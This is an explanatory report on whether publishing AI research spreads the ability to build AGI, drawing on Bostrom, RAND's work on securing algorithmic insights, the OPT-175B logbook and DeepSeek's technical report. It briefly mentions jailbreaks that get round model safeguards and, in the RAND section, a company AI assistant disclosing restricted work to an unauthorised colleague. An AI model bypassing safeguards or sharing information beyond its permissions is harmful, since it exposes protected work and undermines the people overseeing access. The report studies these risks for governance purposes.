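# Information hazards from publishing AI research: how textbooks, papers and design documents spread the ability to build AGI

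## What an information hazard is and what building advanced AI requires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His first examples were the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In artificial intelligence, the information at issue is knowledge of machine learning, in which systems learn from data instead of following rules written by hand. Textbooks, research papers and leaked company files contain this knowledge, and some of it may help readers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom thought a system that reasons better than humans would pose an existential risk, meaning a threat of extinction or of permanent and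 drastic damage to humanity's future.

The definition excludes harm from false information. Bostrom did not estimate how often true information causes harm or weigh that harm against the benefits of knowledge, and he noted that a development can carry risk and still deserve vigorous pursuit. Calling a machine-learning paper an information hazard therefore means only that publishing it carries some risk. A case for withholding it must also address how large the risk is and what everyone else would lose.

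### Data, idea and attention hazards

Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form in which information reaches people. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. A clear AI example is the files that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied from the company's network in 2022 and 2023. They contained detailed information on the chips and software Google uses to train large models.

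An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates risk even without such detail, because a well-prepared reader can work out the rest. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is close to a pure example. Google researchers published it in 2017. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that its inventors used amounts of data and computing power similar to those already available. The idea was what had been missing, and after publication any well-equipped group could try it. Bostrom notes that simply demonstrating something can have some of the same effect, since people who know it is possible are more likely to attempt it. A company that releases a model with a striking new ability therefore shows others that the ability is possible, even if it publishes no paper.

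An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an idea or fact that is already available. Suppose an engineer at a leading laboratory remarks in an interview that one neglected paper, public for years, supplied the method behind the laboratory's latest model. The remark contains no new technique, but it spares rivals a search through thousands of papers. Bostrom makes the same argument about weapons. An adversary faces a vast number of possible avenues, and a pointer to the potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom warns that secrecy can also draw attention, because a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may lead others to infer its value. He cites *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A laboratory that abruptly stops publishing on one topic runs a similar risk.

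### Compute, data and algorithms

Building an AI system takes more than knowing the published research. Sastry and colleagues describe three technical inputs, the "AI triad". *Data* is the text, images and other material a model learns from. *Algorithms* are the procedures that turn data into a model, including the model's architecture and training method. *Compute* is computing power from specialised chips. Developers also need people with the skill to combine these inputs.

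Publications supply algorithms, help train the people who build AI, and sometimes explain how others gathered and filtered their data, but they cannot supply chips. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share and which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making them.

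Researchers measure training compute, the calculation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 40 years to finish that run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions of dollars. A single run is also a small part of what a leading developer pays for. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million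 H100 chips at the end of 2025 and has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, illustrate the constraint. Both have skilled researchers and release competitive models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power overseas. Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, partly because American companies have become better at blocking *distillation*, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one. New American chip restrictions could delay the model further.

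These delays are good evidence that developers who know the methods still need chips. They do not show that knowledge is unimportant, because distillation is itself a way of extracting knowledge from a rival's system. Better algorithms can also make up for some of the missing compute. In November 2026 Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says its new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

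Knowledge can also save compute by showing which experiments to skip. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A leaked record of which experiments worked may therefore save a rival a lot of compute, because the rival can skip many of the others. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that the compute barrier may also weaken as developers learn to make capable models smaller and to spread training across machines in different places. Information would then make up a larger share of what a would-be builder lacks.

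### Textbooks, papers, design documents and tacit knowledge

A *textbook* teaches the settled part of a field in order, with definitions, derivations and exercises, to readers who do not yet know it. Writing one takes time because its authors must collect what many papers established and drop what did not last. *Deep Learning*, the widely used textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, came out in 2016 and does not cover the transformer, which was introduced a year later. A textbook mostly adds to the number of people who can work in the field, and specialists will seldom find an unfamiliar technique in it.

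A *paper* reports a new result to other specialists, usually with a method, some experiments and a comparison with earlier work. Machine learning researchers often first release a paper as a *preprint*, which they post publicly, usually on the arXiv server, before or without peer review. Most readers outside a laboratory first learn of an *algorithmic insight* from a paper. The research organisation RAND uses this term for know-how that materially improves AI systems. But papers are poor building instructions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Papers Don't Tell You* that authors write for their peers, give little thought to anyone who wants to rebuild the work, and routinely omit implementation details.

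A *design document* is a detailed record of how a group builds a particular system, such as a training recipe, a configuration, a log of experiments, or an internal specification. Builders write it for their colleagues, who need the settings that a paper leaves out. Ding's files were design documents. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they ran to more than two thousand pages and covered the architecture of Google's custom chips, the software through which the chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

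A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The theft convictions do not establish whether a competent team could have built the supercomputer from the stolen pages.

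*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain by practice and never fully write down. Li and colleagues apply three types described by Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, to machine learning. Relational tacit knowledge is what authors omit because they assume readers know the earlier work, such as how to adapt a component from a cited paper. Somatic tacit knowledge comes from experience, such as the ability to tell from a training log that the code has a bug. Collective tacit knowledge consists of a research community's shared habits, including its training tricks and usual ways of preparing data.

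Li and colleagues turn the classification into a definition that researchers can test. They consider all the decisions that a person or program must get right to reproduce a paper's code, and ask which resources make each one possible. They start with the paper alone, then add the papers it cites and those papers' code, then feedback from running an attempted reproduction, and finally the wider community's implementations and feedback from running those. A decision counts as tacit if the paper alone does not determine it but the full set of resources does. The definition therefore excludes any skill that even the full set cannot reveal, such as one that only a colleague could teach in person. Because feedback from running code takes compute, anyone rebuilding a very large model needs chips to acquire part of the tacit knowledge.

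### An ability that accumulates

AGI has no single recipe that an official could identify and keep secret, as one could with a pathogen's genome. The ability to build it accumulates from thousands of results, most of them harmless alone and useful for ordinary products. Engineers developed graphics processing units, the chips that made modern neural networks practical, to draw images on screens. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation. Bostrom noted that AI may benefit from advances in neuroscience, cognitive science, probability theory and semiconductor physics, and that technical breakthroughs can be hazardous even when they don't look sinister.

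If 10,000 papers each brought AGI forward by one hour, together they would bring it forward by nearly fourteen months. This sum is too simple, because papers build on one another and other groups would have found many of the results anyway. But no single paper would trouble a reviewer, so someone judging them one at a time could reasonably approve them all without seeing the total effect. Holding back a large share of the papers would also slow progress in translation, medical software and much else.

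### Misuse and faster arrival

People debating dangerous AI publications often conflate two concerns that require different evidence. *Misuse* is harm that someone does with a published tool. For example, a criminal might use an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, to plan a cyberattack. *Faster arrival* is the possibility that publication brings AGI sooner, whoever builds it, leaving less time to make it safe.

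In Bostrom's typology, an *enemy hazard* exists when information makes an actual or potential enemy stronger. A *development hazard* exists when progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, whether or not there is a particular rival. Bostrom admits that the boundary is somewhat vague, and AI research has many borderline cases. Kembery treats both *jailbreaks*, which get round a model's safeguards, and "capability keys", which draw unexpected abilities out of a model without much more compute, as hazardous. Jailbreaks are almost entirely a misuse risk, but a better way of connecting a model to tools and prompts so that it can work as an agent may help a criminal this year and also advance the whole field.

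Researchers can measure misuse by asking what a person can do with the tool that they could not do without it. Developers can respond by repairing safeguards or restricting access, at least while they still control the model. It is harder to measure how much a publication speeds up the arrival of AGI, because nobody will observe both the date AGI arrives and the date it would have arrived without the publication. Sharing results only with well-meaning developers does not help much, since they may be the ones who make AGI arrive sooner.

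Bostrom's discussion of military research shows how this can happen without anyone acting recklessly. If a country cannot keep its weapons secret for more than about one generation, inventing new generations faster may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner, without lengthening the country's lead. Whether openness among AI developers has the same effect depends on assumptions about rivals, which formal models of openness make explicit. Publication also spreads *safety research*, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. People who expect great benefits from AGI may also welcome its earlier arrival.

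The rest of this report is mainly about publication making AGI arrive sooner. How serious that is depends on how much each kind of document adds to what its readers already know, and how soon they would have learned it anyway. It also depends on what withholding research achieves, which could be a delay of years or only a few weeks' head start before another group finds the same idea. Any policy of restraint requires someone to recognise dangerous research before it spreads. Kembery considers it exceptionally difficult to rule out undiscovered jailbreaks and capability keys, because language models behave unpredictably and the science of evaluating them is young.

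## What textbooks, papers and design documents each pass on

The transformer has appeared in nearly every kind of document, so its history shows what each kind adds. A research paper introduced it in 2017. Within a year, programmers had working code and a line-by-line tutorial. Surveys and textbooks took several years longer. Companies now publish long technical reports on models that use the design, but withhold some details.

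### The 2017 paper and its code

Many translation systems before 2017 processed a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A chip could not start on the tenth word until it had finished the ninth, which made training slow. Many of these systems also used *attention*, a calculation that lets a network draw on relevant words elsewhere in the text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the word-by-word processing and built a network around attention alone, so that chips could work on all the words of a training sentence at once. The central calculation fits on one line:

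Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these lists. The dot product of one word's query and another word's key is a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Very large scores push the softmax into a range where the network barely learns, so the network first divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key. Without this division, each score would have variance dₖ if the entries of the queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. "Attention Is All You Need" uses keys of length 64, so the divisor is 8.

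In June 2017, the paper gave readers this idea and evidence that it worked. On English-to-German translation, the larger of its two main models scored 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. That was two points above the best earlier system, and training took less than a third as much computation. The paper also gave most of the details needed to build the models, including the number of layers, the learning-rate formula and the hardware. One machine with eight graphics chips trained the smaller model in 12 hours and the larger one in three and a half days, so many university groups could test the idea themselves. The larger model used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one twenty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

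Readers of "Attention Is All You Need" could skip a few experiments. For example, Vaswani and colleagues had already tried two ways of marking word order and found almost no difference. But they had tried far more than they could report. In a footnote, they credit Niki Parmar with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants", and two other authors with long days of work on Tensor2Tensor, the group's code library.

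Google made the Tensor2Tensor code public. With working code, a reader can run the model before understanding it, or change one part and see what happens. The reader can also check the code for any detail that the paper leaves unclear. Releasing the code therefore added a data hazard to the paper's idea hazard.

### Tutorials and textbooks

People cannot always learn from working code. In April 2018, ten months after "Attention Is All You Need" came out, Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, published a tutorial on it, *The Annotated Transformer* (Rush, 2018). He praised the paper's clarity but reported a common view that the model was hard to implement correctly. His tutorial reprints most of the paper's text and places working code beside each passage, about 400 lines in all.

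Rush also points out which details matter most. The 2017 paper has a short passage on the learning rate, which sets how much the model's parameters change at each step. The rate rises for the first 4,000 steps and then falls. The passage doesn't present this schedule as more important than the settings around it, but Rush says that it is very important and that the model needs it. Rush adds that grouping sentences of similar length makes a large difference to speed, and supplies code to do it. With some extra components, the rebuilt model scored 26.9 on English-to-German translation, close to the 27.3 that Vaswani and colleagues reported for their smaller model.

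In a workshop paper on the tutorial, Rush wrote that most papers contain enough detail for replication, although good results can still be difficult to get. Li and colleagues found that authors routinely omit implementation details. Both can be true, because a paper can define a design completely and still leave readers unsure which settings they can safely change. A tutorial removes some of that uncertainty, so a programmer who had failed to rebuild the transformer from the paper could now succeed. The new hazard was mostly an attention hazard, since Rush was pointing to information already in print.

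Textbooks took longer to cover the transformer. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning*, which has a chapter on it, came out in 2023. In the meantime, surveys taught some of the same material. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) compares the transformer's calculation with the attention methods of 2015, so a newcomer can see what changed. *Transformadores* (2023) explains that history in Spanish. By then researchers had been building large transformers for years, but these works could teach a student enough to read the next paper on the day it appeared.

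A textbook's contribution is hard to measure, because someone who studies one in 2023 may not do original research until years later, and will have learned from many other sources by then. But the number of capable readers affects how quickly every other document has consequences. A paper that only a few hundred people can follow is less of an idea hazard than the same paper would be if a hundred thousand people could follow it.

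Teaching material can eventually reduce a method to a very short program. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published about 200 lines of code that train and run a small GPT, the type of transformer behind ChatGPT. Julio notes in *Demystifying AI* that the program uses no machine-learning libraries. In *microgpt*, Karpathy describes the file as the full algorithmic content of such a model and calls everything else "just efficiency". But nobody could train a competitive model with this program, because plain Python is far too slow. Most of what companies still guard lies in the efficiency, the data and the further training that turns a basic model into a useful one.

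### Technical reports

Some companies publish much of that efficiency work. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a long account of how it built the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that is still a transformer, seven years after the original paper, but with many modifications. The most important is a *mixture of experts*. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to eight of them. One further expert handles every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which saves a lot of computation.

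If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier designers penalised the model during training for uneven use, but a strong penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek's main solution was to add a small adjustment to each expert's score when the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. A specialist could explain the whole method to another in a minute, and the report also gives the size of the change, 0.001, and when DeepSeek stopped making it, after 14.3 trillion tokens.

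Other passages describe engineering problems and how to fix them. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones. Its engineers found that Nvidia's chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the results. They worked around this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 multiplications. Without this account, a rival could have lost weeks finding the cause of the same problem.

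Most of the underlying ideas built on earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture of experts from Google's GShard in 2020 to Mixtral, a model released in January 2024, and to a paper DeepSeek published the same month. Many more papers on the method followed during 2024. Someone who read them all would have had dozens of variants to choose from but little evidence about which would work in a very large model. DeepSeek's report identified one combination that did, so it carried an attention hazard as well as a data hazard.

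The report also let outsiders check DeepSeek's surprising claim that training took 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the published parameters and arrives at about 2.5 million hours. Its dollar estimate is about half of DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper computation. The close match in hours gave other developers good reason to believe they could train such a model on a similar budget.

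DeepSeek reports that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with more mathematics, programming and languages than before, but does not name the sources or give the proportions. Its cost figure also leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) estimates that experiments in some cases take ten times as much computation as the final training run. At that ratio, DeepSeek's experiments would have cost about $56 million. The report describes the choices DeepSeek settled on after those experiments and includes a few comparisons, but a rival who wanted to improve on those choices would have to repeat many of the experiments it leaves out.

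### The OPT-175B logbook

A design document can contain what a report leaves out, but outsiders rarely see one. The best public example is the 114-page logbook that Meta released in May 2022 for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. On-call engineers kept the logbook while the model trained, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022.

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained a model at Meta to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. They largely copied the design and settings that OpenAI had published, partly to reduce the risk of instability. Hardware failures still led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team replaced more than 100 computers. They estimate that the software also restarted itself at least 70 times.

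The model itself also failed. Several times the *loss*, a measure of prediction error that should fall during training, shot up instead. The team learned to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate and continue. Failures tended to coincide with a collapse in a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero, and with a jump in the size of the signals in the network's last layer. The team therefore chose copies from points where the scaling factor had not collapsed and the signals were about to shrink.

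Zhang and colleagues also describe attempts that did not work. They switched to a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor fixed some failed runs but not others. They dropped parts of a public text collection after tests on a much smaller model suggested those parts made training less stable. Someone planning a similar run could read this in an hour and avoid several expensive mistakes. The paper gives the main lessons in about a page and refers readers to the logbook for exact settings.

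*OPT-175B*, a reference page on the run, estimates from the total computation and the speed of the chips that training was under way for only 52% to 59% of the period. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the estimate uses the highest speed that Meta reported.

Meta had far less trouble with a much larger system two years later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the system spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) puts the cluster at 16,384 chips, compared with 992 for OPT-175B. Newer chips probably account for some of the improvement, but automatic recovery clearly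 accounts for much of it.

The lesson behind such an improvement can be short enough for any engineer to pass on in two sentences. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares two of another developer's early training jobs, which staff restarted by hand, with its training of a 123-billion-parameter model a month later. The later job lost much less progress, after the developers had improved their software, begun saving the model more often, and added a way to save the current state before a job stopped.

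Meta AI published the logbook deliberately, citing guidelines on responsible publication from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. It said the notes would help other researchers build on its work, and argued that restricted access to large models was slowing research on bias and toxicity. In a later post, it said it hoped the logbook would help newcomers. In *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a student on an online machine-learning course recommends it to classmates as a look at how research happens. Survey authors have also used its failure counts. These examples show that people can also learn from a design document, but nobody has measured how much time the logbook saved in later training runs.

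Few developers have followed Meta's example. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models that includes one with 40 billion parameters, notes that complete logbooks have rarely appeared. *LLM360 K2* (2025), from a project that aims to publish everything about its 65-billion-parameter model, lists its almost weekly hardware failures and explains how the team kept four spare groups of chips to replace broken ones. These lessons are mostly about keeping machines running. Leading companies' private records also cover the designs, data mixtures and training methods they tried and rejected.

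### Why private know-how is hard to contain

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published on 20 July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), examines how a company might protect such knowledge. It uses the term "algorithmic insight" for new know-how that improves the first stage of training, the later training that makes a basic model more capable, or the way a finished model runs. The term excludes trained models, raw data and general knowledge that is already public. The transformer was therefore an algorithmic insight in early 2017, but its basic design is now common knowledge.

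A trained model is a very large file that a company can keep on guarded servers. An insight may be very short, and may exist at once in code, slides, messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is attention in the transformer, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call. DeepSeek's adjustment for overloaded experts is just as easy to pass on. Outsiders can also infer some insights, such as the idea of a reasoning model, from a product's behaviour.

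A complete training system may need tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could repeat from memory, so its size gives it some protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a group without the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen recipe might still sell it to someone better equipped. An insight can be worth more to a well-equipped rival than a stolen model, because the rival can apply it to every model it trains afterwards.

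The RAND report lists 44 routes by which an insight could leak, in nine categories. Four categories concern attacks on software, passwords and access controls. The others cover AI tools, human sources, surveillance of data and networks, physical access, and suppliers. RAND had already identified 38 of the routes in a 2024 report on protecting trained models. The six new ones include former employees, conversations in which someone draws out information, and people reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. These matter more for insights than for trained models because a person can remember an insight. The experts RAND consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who let something slip at a conference or a party. A company's own AI assistant could also reveal restricted work to a colleague without permission to see it. A laboratory that only stops publishing leaves nearly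 all of these routes open.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then describe five levels of protection, each matched to a stronger adversary. Every level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Adversary | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 | Very little |
| 2 | Professional hackers with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Small; teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
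| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and disloyal employees | Noticeable; formal barriers between projects, no personal devices for research, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies, with up to $10 million | Heavy; isolated networks, no coding assistants that run on outside servers, limits on travel and remote work, review of publications |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | Severe; no remote work on protected insights, security-cleared staff, possibly living quarters on site |

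The main defence at every level above the first is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This hinders AI research, where people often make progress by combining results from different areas. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates and might require government help, and that some preparations would take years. They take no position on which insights a company should protect.

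Their judgments come mainly from 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten of whom contributed remotely. Participants filled in worksheets about which attacks each adversary could carry out and which defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for real cases. Experts answered yes or no for each attack, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it is common or that a company would lose much from it.

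The group was also made up mostly of security specialists, and RAND lists only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety. Their agreement that people are the weakest point is useful, because security specialists have seen many leaks in other industries, but their views on how much secrecy would slow AI research deserve less weight. Professional background also affected the answers. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential. The experts largely agreed that strict security would be expensive but disagreed about whether it was worth it. A company cannot settle that disagreement without knowing what the theft of a particular insight would cost, which RAND did not try to estimate.

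The table below compares the documents in this history. Each delay is the time between the original work and its appearance in that form. Most of the delays are based on one or two cases, so they are only a rough guide.

| Document | What it contains | Typical delay | Who reads it | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A new idea, evidence that it works, and the main settings | Weeks to months | Specialists | Idea hazard |
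| Released code | A working version with every detail settled | Often alongside the paper, or within months | Programmers and researchers | Data hazard |
| Tutorial | A guided rebuild and advice on which details matter | About a year | Programmers and students | Attention hazard |
| Textbook or survey | Settled methods, with the background to understand them | Five years or more | Students and people from other fields | Little direct hazard; more people can use the other documents |
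| Technical report | A full design that works at large scale, usually with little about data or failures | Around the model's release | Rival developers and specialists | Data and attention hazards |
| Published logbook | Day-to-day failures, repairs and changes of setting | Months, if it appears at all | Engineers and some students | Data hazard |
| Private design document | Exact recipes, data choices and rejected experiments | None for colleagues; outsiders may never see it | Staff, and anyone who obtains a leak | Data hazard, and an idea hazard if the method is unpublished |

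## Theories of when publishing research does harm

The harm from publishing a document depends on its readers as well as its contents. DeepSeek's account of its chip-precision problem is useless to someone without chips, and redundant for a rival who has already found the same fix. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose weighing these differences by asking whether a publication gives more help to people who would misuse a technology (attackers) or to people who would prevent the misuse (defenders).

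### Attackers and defenders

Publication does less harm if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Researchers often argue that another group is about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to ignore this and to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups each publish because the other nine would, each is right about the others, but only because they all reason the same way. The advice suits a journal or conference that sets a policy for everyone, but it is less persuasive for one researcher who cannot control what the other groups do.

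To use published research, attackers must also notice it and understand it, and they may need money, equipment and further knowledge to apply it. Some defensive research helps them too, since the design of a detector can show how to evade it. The readers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not to have produced it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". This zone differs for each part of a release. A scientific insight helps strong groups that nearly found it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones can write their own from the paper. A trained model's parameters help people who could not afford to train it.

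Publication also helps defenders only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse it. For defenders to use the knowledge, someone must be willing to work on a defence, an effective defence must exist, and people must adopt it. For example, in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, but the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Nuclear engineering is a harder case still, because a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

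### Why computer security is a poor guide

Computer security has a strong tradition of disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the manufacturer, waits, and then publishes. When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019, both the company and its critics borrowed this tradition's vocabulary. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure works for software because of conditions that AI research often lacks. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw without help, because flaws are plentiful and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery.

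Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which can't be patched like software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and it would be hard to stop. A program that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, pay for the computation, and deal with false alarms and the loss of privacy. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to study machine-written fake news. When they filtered out the articles a detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until they retrained the detector on many of them.

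Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They give no number, and their AI examples are mostly of fraud and disinformation. Publishing AI that finds software bugs would be more like publishing software flaws, because its targets can install patches. They also leave out economic growth, scientific progress and other ordinary benefits of publication, so their framework alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

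The main analysis covers only deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to people who cause harm through carelessness. In those cases the fault lies in the technology, so researchers can sometimes fix it before they publish. Applied to AGI, the Goldilocks zone would contain companies that have the chips and engineers to use a new training method but have not discovered it themselves. The defence would be a reliable way of making AGI safe, which does not yet exist. Publishing an algorithmic insight therefore looks worse in this framework than publishing a software flaw, provided that the insight brings AGI closer and that its faster arrival leaves less time for safety work.

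### Bostrom on speed and close races

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom concluded that faster progress was probably not the main danger of openness, by which he meant releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He expected openness to spread existing techniques faster, but he was less sure about its effect on new research. A company that must share every discovery earns less from each one and may invest less in making them. But researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and shared results save other groups from repeating work. Bostrom thought that one developer's decision to publish more would plausibly speed up progress, but that a rule requiring every developer to do so could speed it up or slow it down.

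Bostrom suspected that safety researchers would publish most of their work anyway, so more openness would mainly speed up other AI research. But he expected it to have a modest effect on when advanced AI arrives. He also pointed out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who prioritize those now alive have a reason to want superintelligence sooner if it would greatly extend lives.

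He worried more about a close race at the end. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader has a working system and needs another six months to design and test its controls. It can stop and do that work if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, a less careful rival will overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Close competition does have the advantage of making it less likely that one small group will take all the benefits of AI.

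Bostrom therefore reached a different verdict for each kind of openness:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if little else leaks with them |
| Goals and governance | Generally good; rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush |
| Current capabilities and forecasts | Mixed; governments can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
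| Scientific ideas and source code | Good in the near term, possibly dangerous close to superintelligence |

His view of publishing scientific ideas depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive. If it is far off, today's ideas will have spread widely before the final stage whether or not their discoverers publish them, so publishing now does little to make the race closer. A developer could then publish early and stop later. But a developer that keeps the right to stop cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

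### How much time one idea is worth

A rough calculation shows how much depends on rediscovery. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that a developer needs a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. A new idea cuts training compute 1.3-fold, which turns a $130 million training run into a $100 million one. The idea is worth *t* months of ordinary algorithmic progress, where 3^(*t*/12) = 1.3. Solving for *t* gives:

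*t* = 12 × ln 1.3 / ln 3 ≈ 2.9 months

About four such ideas a year would account for the whole threefold improvement.

Publishing the idea would bring AGI forward by less than 2.9 months, because developers also keep buying chips. If training compute keeps growing at Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold a year, the two trends multiply a developer's effective compute by 15 each year. A 1.3-fold gain then brings AGI forward by 12 × ln 1.3 / ln 15, or about 1.2 months. This assumes that AGI arrives when effective compute reaches a fixed level, which is a considerable simplification.

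Now suppose that rivals would have found the idea themselves six months later. Publication puts them 2.9 months ahead in algorithms, but this advantage disappears once they would have made the discovery anyway. If AGI is still years away, the only lasting effect is the extra research they did in the meantime. Suppose the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute for experiments, so that quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. Cutting the compute each experiment needs by a factor of 1.3 then raises the pace by 14%, which adds about 0.8 months of algorithmic progress over six months. With chips still growing fivefold a year, AGI arrives about 10 days sooner, compared with at least five weeks sooner if the rivals would never have found the idea. If AGI is only a few months away, the rivals would have found the idea too late to make much difference, so publication brings AGI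 forward by nearly the whole five weeks.

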